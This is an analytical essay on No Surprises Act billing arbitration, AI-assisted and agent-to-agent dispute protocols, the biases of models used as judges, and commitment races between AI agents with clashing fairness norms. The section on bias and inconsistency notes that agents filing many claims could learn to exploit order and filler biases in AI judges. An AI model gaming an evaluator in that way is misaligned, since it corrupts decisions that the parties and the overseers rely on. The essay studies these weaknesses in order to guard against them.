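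The system deals with surprise bills, which can arise when a patient chooses a hospital in her insurer's network but is treated there by a radiologist or emergency doctor who isn't in it. About a fifth of hospital admissions that began in the emergency room used to produce such a bill, according to research cited in *Arbitration and Negotiated Prices* (Chartock and Whaley, 2025). Under the No Surprises Act, which passed in 2020 and took effect in 2022, the patient owes only what she would have paid in the network. The insurer and the provider (a doctor, hospital or air ambulance company) must settle the rest between themselves.

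### From the bill to the award

The insurer first sends a payment or a denial. A provider who wants more can open a negotiation period of 30 business days, after which either side can start arbitration. In practice, the provider nearly always starts it. Health plans started only 131 of the 1.19 million disputes in the first half of 2025, according to Becker's *Providers won 88% of No Surprises IDR determinations in early 2025*.

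The arbitrators are private firms that the government certifies. There were fifteen by late 2025. If the two sides can't agree on a firm, the government picks one at random. Each side then submits its final offer. A side that fails to submit one or pay its fees loses by default.

The arbitrator must consider the "qualifying payment amount", a benchmark meant to show what the insurer pays inside its network. It is the median rate in the insurer's contracts in 2019 for the same service in the same area, adjusted for inflation. She also considers the provider's experience and quality, each side's market share, the difficulty of the case and any rates the two sides had already agreed on. She may not consider the provider's list prices, which are usually higher, or what government programs such as Medicare pay, which is usually lower.

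Both sides pay an administrative fee, which was $115 until June 2026 and is now $15. The loser also pays the arbitrator, whose fee in 2026 is $425 to $800 for a single dispute and up to $1,125 for a batch of similar claims (Hoadley and Watts, 2026, *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs...*). Hoadley and Watts note that Congress included the negotiation period, the loser-pays rule and the final-offer rule to encourage compromise.

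### More than a hundred times the forecast

Federal agencies expected about 22,000 disputes a year, but providers filed 2.6 million in 2025 and another 1.75 million in the first half of 2026. Most claims still never reach an arbitrator. *Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* (Duffy and White, 2026) cites a survey by an insurers' trade group in which about 6 percent of eligible claims went to arbitration in 2024. Providers accepted the first payment for about 76 percent and may have negotiated a higher payment for the other 18 percent. If those figures are right, about a quarter of the claims that providers contested ended in arbitration.

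Providers won 85 percent of the decisions in the second half of 2025, according to the *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* from CMS, the federal agency that runs the system. Carelessness by insurers explains little of this, because defaults made up 17 percent of the decisions and providers won 84 percent of the rest.

The table shows the median award when providers won, as a multiple of the benchmark, from Hoadley and Watts's analysis of the federal data.

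| Service | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Anesthesia | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Radiology | 4.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Surgery | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| Neurology | 9.7 | 14.6 | 24.5 |

Some individual awards are much larger. One doctor received $440,000 for a procedure that normally costs the insurer about $10,000, according to Tradeoffs' *Doctors Hated the No Surprises Act* (2026).

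### Offers that didn't moderate

Hoadley and Watts found little sign of offers moving toward the center, although Stevens expected the fear of losing to pull the two sides together. Insurers have stayed near the benchmark, with a median winning offer of 1.05 times that amount in 2025. Kaufman Hall's *Providers prevailing in No Surprises Act disputes* puts the median winning offer among providers at 3.27 times the benchmark in 2023. That median rose to about 4.5 times in 2024 and stayed there in 2025, but the top tenth of winning offers kept climbing, from at least 12 times the benchmark in 2024 to nearly 18 times in 2025.

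Insurers' behavior looks odd under the basic model. Suppose the insurer offers the $100 benchmark, and the doctor asks for $445 and wins 85 percent of the time. Raising the offer by $10 would cost the insurer $1.50 per case on average, because it pays the extra $10 only when it wins. Each additional win would save it $335, plus the arbitrator's fee. The insurer would therefore break even on the higher offer if it won one more case in about 220.

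Perhaps arbitrators' ideal awards are so far above the midpoint that a small concession would not help an insurer win. Insurers may also be thinking about later cases. According to CMS, providers often base their offers on what the same insurer has paid them for out-of-network care, so a generous offer now could become evidence against the insurer next year. Chartock and Whaley found that insurers often offered exactly the benchmark, or nothing, and suspected that these insurers were protesting against the system.

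Providers' offers don't fit the model either. Chartock and Whaley used the method that Ashenfelter and Bloom had applied to New Jersey's police awards and estimated that arbitrators' ideal awards averaged about 11 times the benchmark. If providers had believed that, they should have asked for around 20 times the benchmark. But in Chartock and Whaley's sample, which left out defaults, providers' median winning offer was only about three times the benchmark. Chartock and Whaley distrusted their estimate because insurers won too rarely for the data to show much about how high providers could go before arbitrators chose the insurer's offer.

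In New Jersey, police unions won two thirds of their cases partly because they made cautious offers. Chartock and Whaley doubted that caution explains the providers' record, because many of the heaviest filers are large, well-funded companies backed by private equity. But in the first years nobody knew what the arbitrators would accept, so providers may have started with fairly modest demands, won, and then asked for more. The rising awards fit that explanation, though a shift toward more expensive kinds of cases would also raise some of the figures.

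### Cheap for the doctor, expensive for the insurer

Suppose the benchmark for an emergency visit is $200, a round figure for illustration. The insurer has paid $180 and offers $200 in arbitration. The doctor asks for $630 and has an 85 percent chance of winning, and the arbitrator charges the loser $600. After fees, the doctor can expect about $460 from arbitration. The insurer can expect to spend about $1,090, because it will probably have to pay the arbitrator as well as the doctor. Both would be better off with any settlement between those two figures, which leaves a wide range for bargaining.

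Yet it can make sense for the insurer to refuse, because it is setting a policy for thousands of claims, even though the loser-pays rule gives it a strong reason to settle any one of them. Suppose it has 100 such claims and six go to arbitration. Those six cost it about $5,500 more than its first payments would have. To stop doctors from filing, it would have to offer about $460 at the start, which would cost an extra $28,000 across all 100 claims. If it paid more only to those who threatened to file, more doctors would learn to threaten. Baseball's file-and-trial clubs refuse small compromises for much the same reason.

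The filing fee matters more for small claims. If a scan has a benchmark of $50 and the radiologist asks for $234, she can expect to net about $1 from arbitration under the old $115 fee, much less than the $45 the insurer has already paid. Under the $15 fee, she can expect to net about $101. Combining scans in one batch also lowers the fees per scan.

These sums leave out staff time. Federal agencies once estimated the parties' internal costs at $857 per dispute, which would make most small claims not worth filing one at a time. Large filers must spend much less. Hoadley and Watts found that three organizations accounted for more than three quarters of the individual charges that arbitrators resolved in 2025: Radiology Partners, a national radiology group, with 30 percent; HaloMD, which files disputes for other providers, with 27; and TeamHealth, a physician staffing company, with 20. Many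 small local practices don't appear to use the system. Filing looks less concentrated when each batch is counted as one dispute, with CMS reporting that the top three filers started 38 percent of disputes in late 2025 and the top ten started 66 percent.

HaloMD accounted for only 1 percent of the charges in 2023, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*. HaloMD now advertises a 90 percent win rate. In 2025, Radiology Partners won 96 percent of its disputes and TeamHealth won 95 percent. Chartock and Whaley found that HCA, a hospital chain for which surprise bills are a minor business, won only about half of its cases.

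Experience could explain that difference, because a company with thousands of decisions to study can learn what each arbitrator accepts. They also report that, according to federal officials, providers send arbitrators far more documentation than insurers do. But frequent filers may have stronger claims, or bring kinds of cases that arbitrators treat more generously. Following the same companies over time would help separate these explanations, because a company that is learning should do better with similar claims as it gains experience.

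### Arbitrators who are paid by the case

New Jersey's police arbitrators had to stay acceptable to both sides, but medical arbitrators depend on providers for nearly all their cases. An arbitrator paid per case has a reason to award providers more if generous awards encourage them to file more cases.

Chartock and Whaley added this motive to the standard model. Their arbitrator puts weight α on getting the award right and the rest on income. If f is her fee and k is the number of extra cases that each additional dollar of generosity attracts, she does best with:

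award = ideal award + (1 − α) × f × k / (2 × α)

An arbitrator who cares only about accuracy has α = 1 and awards her ideal. The award rises as α falls, or as the fee or the number of extra cases increases. Real arbitrators must choose one of the two offers, but the prospect of more fees could still lead them to choose the provider's offer when the insurer's is closer to their ideal.

Federal data have included the arbitrator's name in each case since the third quarter of 2025, and the firms' decisions differ greatly. Hoadley and Watts found that Island Peer Review Organization chose the provider's offer in 99.4 percent of its cases in the last quarter of 2025, with a median award of six times the benchmark. Medical Evaluators of Texas chose it in 54.5 percent, with a median award of 1.6 times the benchmark. The firms that were most generous to providers also handled the most cases.

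This fits the model, but it doesn't prove that money influenced anyone's decisions. The provider proposes an arbitrator first, so providers with ambitious claims may choose firms that already favor higher payments. Some firms may have come to favor them for reasons other than money. Two had worked under an earlier New York law that required arbitrators to consider the 80th percentile of doctors' charges, a much higher standard. Chartock and Whaley found that these two chose the provider in 96 percent of their federal cases. Comparing only the cases that the government assigned at random would show how much the firms themselves differ, but not why.

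### Which price is fair?

According to Tradeoffs' *How the No Surprises Act Solved One Problem and Created Another* (2026), the agencies that wrote the original rules wanted arbitrators to choose the offer closest to the benchmark unless there was convincing evidence for a different price. That would have made the arbitrator's ideal award fairly predictable, and in the basic model, predictable arbitrators bring offers closer together. Providers sued, arguing that the benchmark should count no more than the other factors, and a federal court in Texas struck down the instruction. Arbitrators now have a list of factors but no official guidance on how to weigh them.

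Providers also argue that the benchmark is too low. A gynecologist who doesn't deliver babies may sign a contract that includes the insurer's standard rate for deliveries. She has no reason to bargain over that rate, so it can be very low, but insurers could still count it when they calculated the median. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* that under the law insurers can't count these "ghost rates" and must count bonuses and incentive payments. Six of the seventeen judges disagreed on both points. They thought that a doctor "provides" a service by making it available, and that nobody could work out which services thousands of doctors would never perform.

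The majority cited providers' high win rate, and the many awards above the benchmark, as evidence that the benchmark was too low. This evidence is weak because overgenerous arbitrators would produce the same figures. Prices from other sources are a better test. Chartock and Whaley compared the benchmark with the rates that insurers must now publish and found that they matched closely. For a common type of emergency visit, the median award was higher than about 98.5 percent of negotiated rates.

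This comparison doesn't fully answer the providers' objection, since the published rates may include ghost rates too. Ghost rates should also matter least for emergency visits, because emergency doctors provide those visits and have reason to bargain over the price. The problem could be worse in surgery and neurology, where awards are the highest multiples of the benchmark. A provider-side press release, *Big Surprise for The No Surprises Act*, describes a study that found insurers' reported benchmarks were often below their true median rates.

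Insurers' actual payments are harder to dispute, since nobody bills for a service they never perform. Elevance Health's *Arbitration Outcomes for Out-of-Network Medical Bills Under the No Surprises Act* (2025) found that payments after arbitration in 2023 were two to three times what in-network providers received for the same services. Elevance is an insurer with a stake in the answer, but its result is in line with Chartock and Whaley's. The benchmark may well be too low for some services, but ordinary in-network prices would have to be more than four times the benchmark to match the median winning award in 2025.

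Doctors reply that in-network prices aren't necessarily fair, because large insurers can dictate them, and that arbitration finally lets doctors win a reasonable rate. Bloomberg Law's *Employers, Insurers Call for Agency Help on Surprise Bill Arbitration* reports that insurers and employers say arbitration should be a "backstop" and that providers are using it to set prices, including for planned procedures. The two sides disagree about whether a fair price is what the market pays or what it would pay if insurers had less power, and more accurate data on contracts can't settle that disagreement.

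### Effects on ordinary contracts

A doctor who expects to do well in arbitration has less reason to join an insurer's network. *The No Surprises Act's Surprises* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that network participation fell in the specialties and states that the law affected most, and that medical groups became less likely to be in networks after their first favorable award. This resembles the chilling effect, but it weakens negotiation over whole contracts as well as single bills. The timing makes a causal link plausible, though a group already planning to leave its networks might also start filing disputes.

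The Congressional Budget Office had expected the law to lower premiums by up to 1 percent. But Hoadley and Watts estimated that arbitration cost $16.6 billion in 2025, counting awards above the benchmark, fees and paperwork. Using a narrower measure, the Employee Benefit Research Institute estimated that awards added $8.39 billion to what health plans owed that year (Atta 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). The $16.6 billion estimate depends heavily on the disputed benchmark, but it would fall by only about $2.3 billion even if fair prices were twice the benchmark.

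### The 2026 rule and proposals for reform

The rule that cut the filing fee to $15 is also meant to revive negotiation. The two sides will have to negotiate through a federal website, where the insurer must respond within 15 business days (Hananoki, Rangel and colleagues, 2026, *Federal IDR Process Overhaul Finalized*). The lower fee took effect in June 2026, but the website's negotiation feature isn't due until 2027. Providers can put up to 50 charges in one batch. The agencies expect the fee cut to increase disputes by about 30 percent, but expect other changes to cut ineligible filings by at least half. They had proposed raising the fee to $150, or $75 for small disputes, according to HFMA's *Dispute resolution likely to be more disruptive*.

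Duffy and White suggest that Congress allow higher fees, or fees that vary with the size of the dispute, because current law lets the agencies charge only enough to cover their costs. Varying the fees makes sense because a flat fee large enough to discourage a radiologist from disputing the payment for a $50 scan would not deter a surgeon seeking six figures. Surgery and neurology together made up about a tenth of disputes from 2023 to 2025, but about 30 percent of the money awarded.

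Chartock and Whaley instead propose letting arbitrators consult published prices and making arbitration firms compete for temporary licenses, with renewal depending partly on whether they use those prices. Before the federal law took effect, Washington State gave its arbitrators data on actual prices and had fewer than 150 cases a year. Other features of this one small state system may explain the low number.

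In October 2026 Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman who helped write the No Surprises Act, introduced a bill to abolish its arbitration system, according to *New bill would overhaul the No Surprises Act's arbitration process* (Halleman, 2026). Hoadley and Watts list one possible replacement as a payment standard, in which the law would fix what insurers owe, perhaps as a multiple of in-network rates. That would remove the incentive to file disputes and the arbitrators' incentive to attract them. But Congress would have to choose the fair price itself. If it tied that price to the current benchmark, every ghost rate would directly lower what doctors receive.

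## Arbitration services and protocols built for AI agents

Medical arbitrators charge several hundred dollars to decide a billing dispute, which is too much for most small disputes. AI could make these decisions far cheaper. It is also creating new disputes, because businesses now use AI agents, which can buy services and accept contract terms without a person checking each deal. By late 2026, a large arbitration provider was using AI to draft awards, a group of companies had published a format for recording the terms that agents accept, and two authors had proposed protocols for disputes between agents. Nearly all of this work concerns rights arbitration, which decides whether someone broke an existing agreement.

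### AI drafts the award and a human signs it

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator began with low-value construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. The association now also offers it for other commercial disputes between two parties, still without a hearing, according to its *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* page. Two companies could use it to settle a dispute between their AI agents, although it isn't designed for agents.

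Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the claimant pays $2,500 and states what it wants, and the other side has 10 business days to respond. The claimant then submits its evidence, the respondent answers and the claimant replies, with 10 business days for each step. The AI summarizes both sides' claims and evidence, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

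The association expects this to shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The filings alone would take eight weeks if both sides used the full time allowed by the rules, so the 30–45 day estimate seems to depend on the parties filing early.

The association's article *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes the human role as central. How well that role protects the parties depends on how carefully the human arbitrator checks the draft. If she misses a mistake, the parties can ask her to correct clerical and calculation errors, but not to reconsider her decision. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that US courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. Courts can overturn an award for reasons such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding her powers.

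An award without a human signature would have a weaker legal basis. Amy Schmitz, another law professor, doubted that the 1925 Federal Arbitration Act would make a purely AI decision enforceable. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case, but a federal court dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction. California's Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI.

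### Proving what two agents agreed

An arbitrator needs to know the terms of an agreement before deciding whether an agent broke it. Two agents can make a deal in seconds, and their owners may later produce different versions of the terms. The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to prevent this. Its contributors include Google and IBM.

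Under the Legal Context Protocol, a seller puts a small file at a standard address on its website. The file is only required to contain a link to the seller's terms, according to the protocol's *The Standard*, but it can also contain a hash, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a word. *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a process in which the buyer's agent checks the terms against the hash before paying, and the payment record includes the hash. Each side keeps a copy of the terms, so if they later disagree, either can recompute the hash from its copy and see whether it matches the one in the payment record.

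A match proves which document applied, but not that its terms were fair or that anyone followed them. The association acknowledges that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable.

The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an advisory part of the specification, describes an optional field for naming a dispute procedure and a jurisdiction, along with a hash of the arbitration clause. An agent could then check how an arbitrator would handle a disagreement before committing to the deal. The parties choose the procedure, and for small purchases they may prefer something cheaper than arbitration, such as holding the payment until delivery. A related specification, Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, sets out a full sequence from filing to ruling, appeal and enforcement.

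### A $5,000 claim about a slow service

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) proposes a standard set of messages for disputes involving AI agents. It is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one expired on April 17, 2026. It is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard, though it lists Kotecha's company, Consulate, as its first user.

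In the draft's example, one company's agent claims $5,000 from another because a service took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond. The agent files a signed claim that refers to the contract and to the agreement on how to resolve disputes. The signature shows whose key the sender used and that nobody has altered the message since, but not that the claim is true or that the company wanted its agent to file it.

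The other agent can admit or deny each part of the claim, offer a defense and file a counterclaim, which is for $2,000 in the example. If the agent doesn't respond, the service running the case may rule against it by default, under the rules the parties have accepted.

Both sides then submit evidence, such as a week of response times with 15,000 entries. Each file needs a hash, a timestamp and a signature. Each event in the case also includes the hash of the event before it, so if anyone later changed or removed a filing, the hashes would no longer match. These checks protect evidence only after someone submits it, so a company could falsify its logs beforehand, sign them and pass every check.

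In the draft's example, a panel of two AI arbitrators and one human decides the case. The draft suggests a public registry where parties can look up arbitrators' qualifications and bias audit results. In its sample entries, a human has a "fairness score" of 0.94 and an AI has 0.91. But each service chooses how to select and audit its arbitrators, so scores from different services might not be comparable.

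The panel awards the full $5,000 and issues the award in two formats, a PDF for people and structured data for software. All three arbitrators sign it, so anyone can verify who made the award and what it orders, but the signatures aren't evidence that the reasoning is good.

The award can name a smart contract, a program that moves money automatically, to enforce the decision. This works only if the program already controls enough of the losing side's money. Otherwise, the winner may still have to go to court, where the legal doubts about AI decisions would matter again.

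### A hotel in the wrong Portland

A record of what an agent did may not show whether it did what its owner wanted. *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP)* (Stone, 2026) separates disputes that code can settle, such as an invalid signature, from those that require judgment. According to figures Stone cites from Kleros, an online arbitration service, about 40 percent of cases concern unclear instructions rather than whether someone did the work. The proposal is an individual internet draft, not an adopted standard, and this version, dated April 25, 2026, has passed the six-month limit for such drafts.

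Before an agent starts making deals, its owner signs an "Arbitration Mandate" that names a pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. The agent can report a problem, but only its owner or someone the owner authorizes can file a dispute. AI arbitrators decide disputes worth up to $1,000, and humans decide larger ones. Filing costs 10 percent of the transaction, with a $1 minimum for small disputes, so it is affordable for purchases too small to justify the AI Arbitrator's $2,500 fee.

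Stone illustrates this with a $250 hotel booking. A business wants a room in Portland, Oregon, but its instructions don't name the state, and its agent books one in Portland, Maine. The agreement includes no test for whether a booking is correct. An AI arbitrator returns $175 to the business and gives the seller $75. The business also loses half of its $25 filing fee, so it recovers a net $162.50.

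This is conventional arbitration. Suppose the arbitrator instead had to pick one side's offer, and that its ideal award was $175. If the buyer demanded the full $250 and the seller offered nothing, the buyer would get the full amount, because $175 is closer to $250 than to zero. But if the seller offered $125, the seller would win and save $50 compared with the split. A final-offer rule would have given the seller a good reason to offer a partial refund.

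Under the draft's default rule, the buyer automatically gets a full refund if the AI arbitrators miss their four-hour deadline, so a buyer with a weak case would benefit from an overloaded panel. Stone proposes limiting how many disputes each owner can file, which would reduce this risk. Vague instructions may be harder to fix. The acknowledgments include an estimate of only a 25 percent chance that the typical agreement would contain good enough criteria for judging the work.

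### Whether any of them can set new terms

None of these systems has a procedure designed for interest arbitration, and none includes a final-offer procedure.

| System | What it does | Who decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | Resolves claims between two parties | A human, starting from an AI draft | Any award |
| Legal Context Protocol | Records terms and can name a dispute procedure | Whoever the parties choose | Depends on the procedure they choose |
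| Agentic Dispute Protocol | Carries claims, evidence and awards | AI, humans or both | Depends on the method they choose |
| Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol | Divides a disputed payment | AI up to $1,000, humans above | Full payment, full refund or a split |

The boundary isn't always clear. The arbitrator in the Portland case had to fill a gap in the agreement, which is close to writing a new term. The AI Arbitrator's rules also let a claimant ask for something other than money, so two companies might try to submit a dispute over next year's price. But the procedure is set up for one side's claim against the other, not for both sides to propose terms for a new deal.

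Adding final-offer arbitration wouldn't require much new technology. The American Arbitration Association already has separate rules for it, and a seller could name them in the Legal Context Protocol's dispute field. Kotecha's protocol allows extra message fields, which agents could use to exchange sealed offers. Each agent would send a hash of its offer and reveal the figure only after both hashes had arrived, so neither could change its offer after seeing the other's.

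The protocols that agents use to communicate don't fill the gap either. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out that Google's Agent2Agent protocol specifies how agents exchange messages but doesn't ensure that the resulting deal is fair or efficient. They tested two language models on simple bargaining tasks, with 30 trials per condition. The models reached agreement in about 97 and 93 percent of trials when they bargained freely, and in every trial when they had to follow a structured procedure. But when three agents had to find a fair allocation, only 4.2 percent of trials succeeded, and the researchers treated that part of the experiment as a failure. Deadlocks between two agents may be rare in routine deals, but these tasks had a known best answer, which disputes about fairness often lack.

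### AI mediators

An AI mediator could help people settle a dispute without deciding it for them. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played a seller arguing with an angry customer over a basketball jersey. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the customer. The two sides had to settle a refund, apologies and the negative reviews they had posted about each other. Some pairs had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator and the rest had no mediator.

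Talks failed in 47 percent of disputes with the AI mediator, 58 percent with a human mediator and 54 percent without a mediator. Each group had only 50 to 59 disputes, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with the AI mediator, compared with no mediator, reducing failures by about 25 percentage points or increasing them by about 11.

Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI's messages, while the human mediators' messages had no clear effect. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the humans. For example, it might propose that the buyer return the jersey for a refund while both sides revised their reviews. There was weaker evidence that it helped people find better deals when their priorities differed.

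Professional mediators might have done much better than the online workers in this experiment. Both kinds of mediator could also see each side's priorities, which people in a real dispute may not want to reveal.

### Agreement with past rulings

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested language models on disputes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. When traders contest an outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. The researchers gave five models 259 disputed questions and told them to search only for information from before the vote. They asked each model three times and used the majority answer.

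| Model | Agreed with the final vote | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71% | 86% |

An arbitrator can be fairly consistent and still disagree with the vote more than a quarter of the time, as the last model did. Wen and colleagues note that all five models did better than chance. But always answering "no" might also beat chance if most disputed questions are resolved that way. The models may also have found later reports despite their instructions. Newer models could do better than these five.

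Even perfect agreement with token holders' votes wouldn't show that a model was fair. One disputed question, with more than $200 million in trades, was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, but the token holders voted that this didn't count, which many traders thought was unfair. A model that agreed with the vote would be marked correct even if the traders were right.

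*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) presents a test of AI judges that doesn't need a correct answer. It uses 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Models argued each side with varying skill, and other models acted as judges. If the verdict changes when a better advocate argues the same facts, skill is influencing the result. A good judge should be open to persuasion, so some change is desirable, but too much would favor whichever party could afford the better AI agent.

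A model may also miss the difference between strong and weak legal work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. It gave the best answer 90 points and a much worse one 85. It scored every answer higher than the human examiners did and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses they had found.

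### Bias and inconsistency

Some biases come from features of a filing that shouldn't matter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had eight models judge pairs of written answers, then reversed the order of each pair. A small model changed its verdict 32 percent of the time, and stronger ones about 12 to 15 percent. Adding harmless filler to an answer also affected verdicts, though much less with the stronger models. The answers weren't from legal disputes, but agents that file thousands of claims could learn to exploit the same weaknesses.

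AI arbitrators often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel can improve on a single arbitrator. If five models were each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be right 94 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives 82 percent. This matters for Stone's proposal, which sends appeals in small cases to a panel of five. The draft recommends using a varied pool of arbitrators and checking for pairs that tend to rule alike.

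Models may also favor writing that resembles their own. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,245 job-seeker profiles in which models favored applications written by a model from their own family, with measured bias of 67 to 82 percent. An AI arbitrator might favor a party whose agent runs on a related model. Kotecha's sample registry lists the model behind each AI arbitrator, which would at least let the other side notice the connection and object.

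Shifting standards would be a particular problem for final-offer arbitration. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models often change their criteria depending on which answers they are comparing. If an AI arbitrator's criteria change with every pair of offers, it may have no stable ideal award for the parties to predict. Having the models write down their criteria first and apply them to every pair substantially reduced the inconsistency. An AI arbitrator could likewise write its criteria before seeing any offers and publish them, so that both parties could read them before deciding what to ask for.

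## AI agents committed to different standards of fairness

An AI agent may be able to make a demand it can never take back. Its owner could write the demand into its code, or the agent could hand the negotiation to a successor that can only follow fixed instructions. Other agents could then inspect the code or the instructions to confirm that the demand is final.

An agent can gain a lot by committing first. Kokotajlo (2019) explained why in *The Commitment Races problem*, using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little about the other, even though both would be safer if they learned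 more first.

AIs that want only a fair deal can still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are standard formulas for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, will get nothing if they disagree, and the second can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 66.7 and the second 33.3, because the first could have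 used twice as much. If each agent follows the formula that favors it, their demands total 116.7 units, even though each demand is fair under one of the formulas.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, but neither can immediately verify the other's commitment, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out about the other's. They could instead promise to back down if the demands clash, but DiGiovanni points out that each might then expect the other to exploit the promise by asking for more.

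For example, suppose that agents A and B must divide 100 units of profit from a joint project. A's owner supplied 60 percent of the money, and B's owner did 60 percent of the work. Each agent thinks profit should be split in proportion to contributions, counts only the contribution that favors its owner, and has committed to demanding 60. If neither accepts less, the project fails and each gets 10.

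### Agents trained on different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of failure in simple learning agents, which were far less capable than today's language models. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. An impartial person could defend Bach, which gives the higher total; Stravinsky, which is better for the worse-off player; or tossing a coin between them, which maximizes the product of the average payoffs, as the Nash solution requires.

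Pairs that had trained separately did slightly worse than pairs that had trained together, even when both agents followed the same standard. When they followed different standards, cooperation fell sharply. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents also punished their partners for following a different standard, as if that were cheating.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable standards and let them switch when the other agent seemed to be following a different one. This greatly improved cooperation, which failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts either of two standards ends up following whichever one its partner insists on. Each agent therefore has a reason to insist on the standard it prefers.

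Stastny and colleagues also noted that agents could hold higher-order norms, which are rules for what to do when ordinary norms conflict. An arbitration clause would be one. Agents could disagree about higher-order norms too, which becomes a serious problem when they have to choose an arbitrator.

### Accepting less only if the other side also loses

Without involving a third party, agents can do much better than the 10 units they would get from conflict. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how, using four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Over four rounds, each player therefore gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

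Suppose the second player will cooperate in three rounds but insists on defecting in the other one while the first player cooperates. The first would get 9 and the second 14. The first seems to have a reason to agree, since 9 is better than 8, but if other players can read its code and see that it accepts such deals, they will never offer anything better. Yudkowsky concluded that it should refuse.

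Suppose the second player sincerely believes that 11 for the first player and 13 for itself is fair, while the first believes that 12 each is fair. If the first player accepts 11 and 13, it rewards the second for a self-serving idea of fairness. Yudkowsky suggested that the first player could safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second. The second player then gets less than the 12 it would have got by adopting the first player's standard, so it gains nothing by keeping its own. Both still do better than the 8 they would get from defecting throughout. His rule is to accept a deal one considers unfair only if it leaves both sides worse off than the deal one considers fair.

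A commenter, Stuart, proposed giving each player what the other thinks it deserves, which here means 11 for the first player and 12 for the second. Both do better than under Yudkowsky's compromise. Another commenter objected that the second player would get 12 whatever it thought the first deserved, so it could name an insultingly low figure without losing anything. The small penalty in Yudkowsky's compromise prevents that.

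In the 100-unit dispute, each agent thinks the other deserves 40. Stuart's rule would give each 40 and waste the other 20, while Yudkowsky's would give each slightly less than 40. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a harsher penalty, in which each side destroys anything the other takes beyond what it considers fair, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short. If both sides demand 51, each ends up with 47. If both demand 60, each ends up with only 20, and 60 units are wasted. The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in its argument that agents could easily avoid commitment races, but still thought such a rule might keep small clashes from escalating.

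So if the agents can agree to follow Yudkowsky's rule, an arbitration clause is worth adding only when it gives each of them more than about 40.

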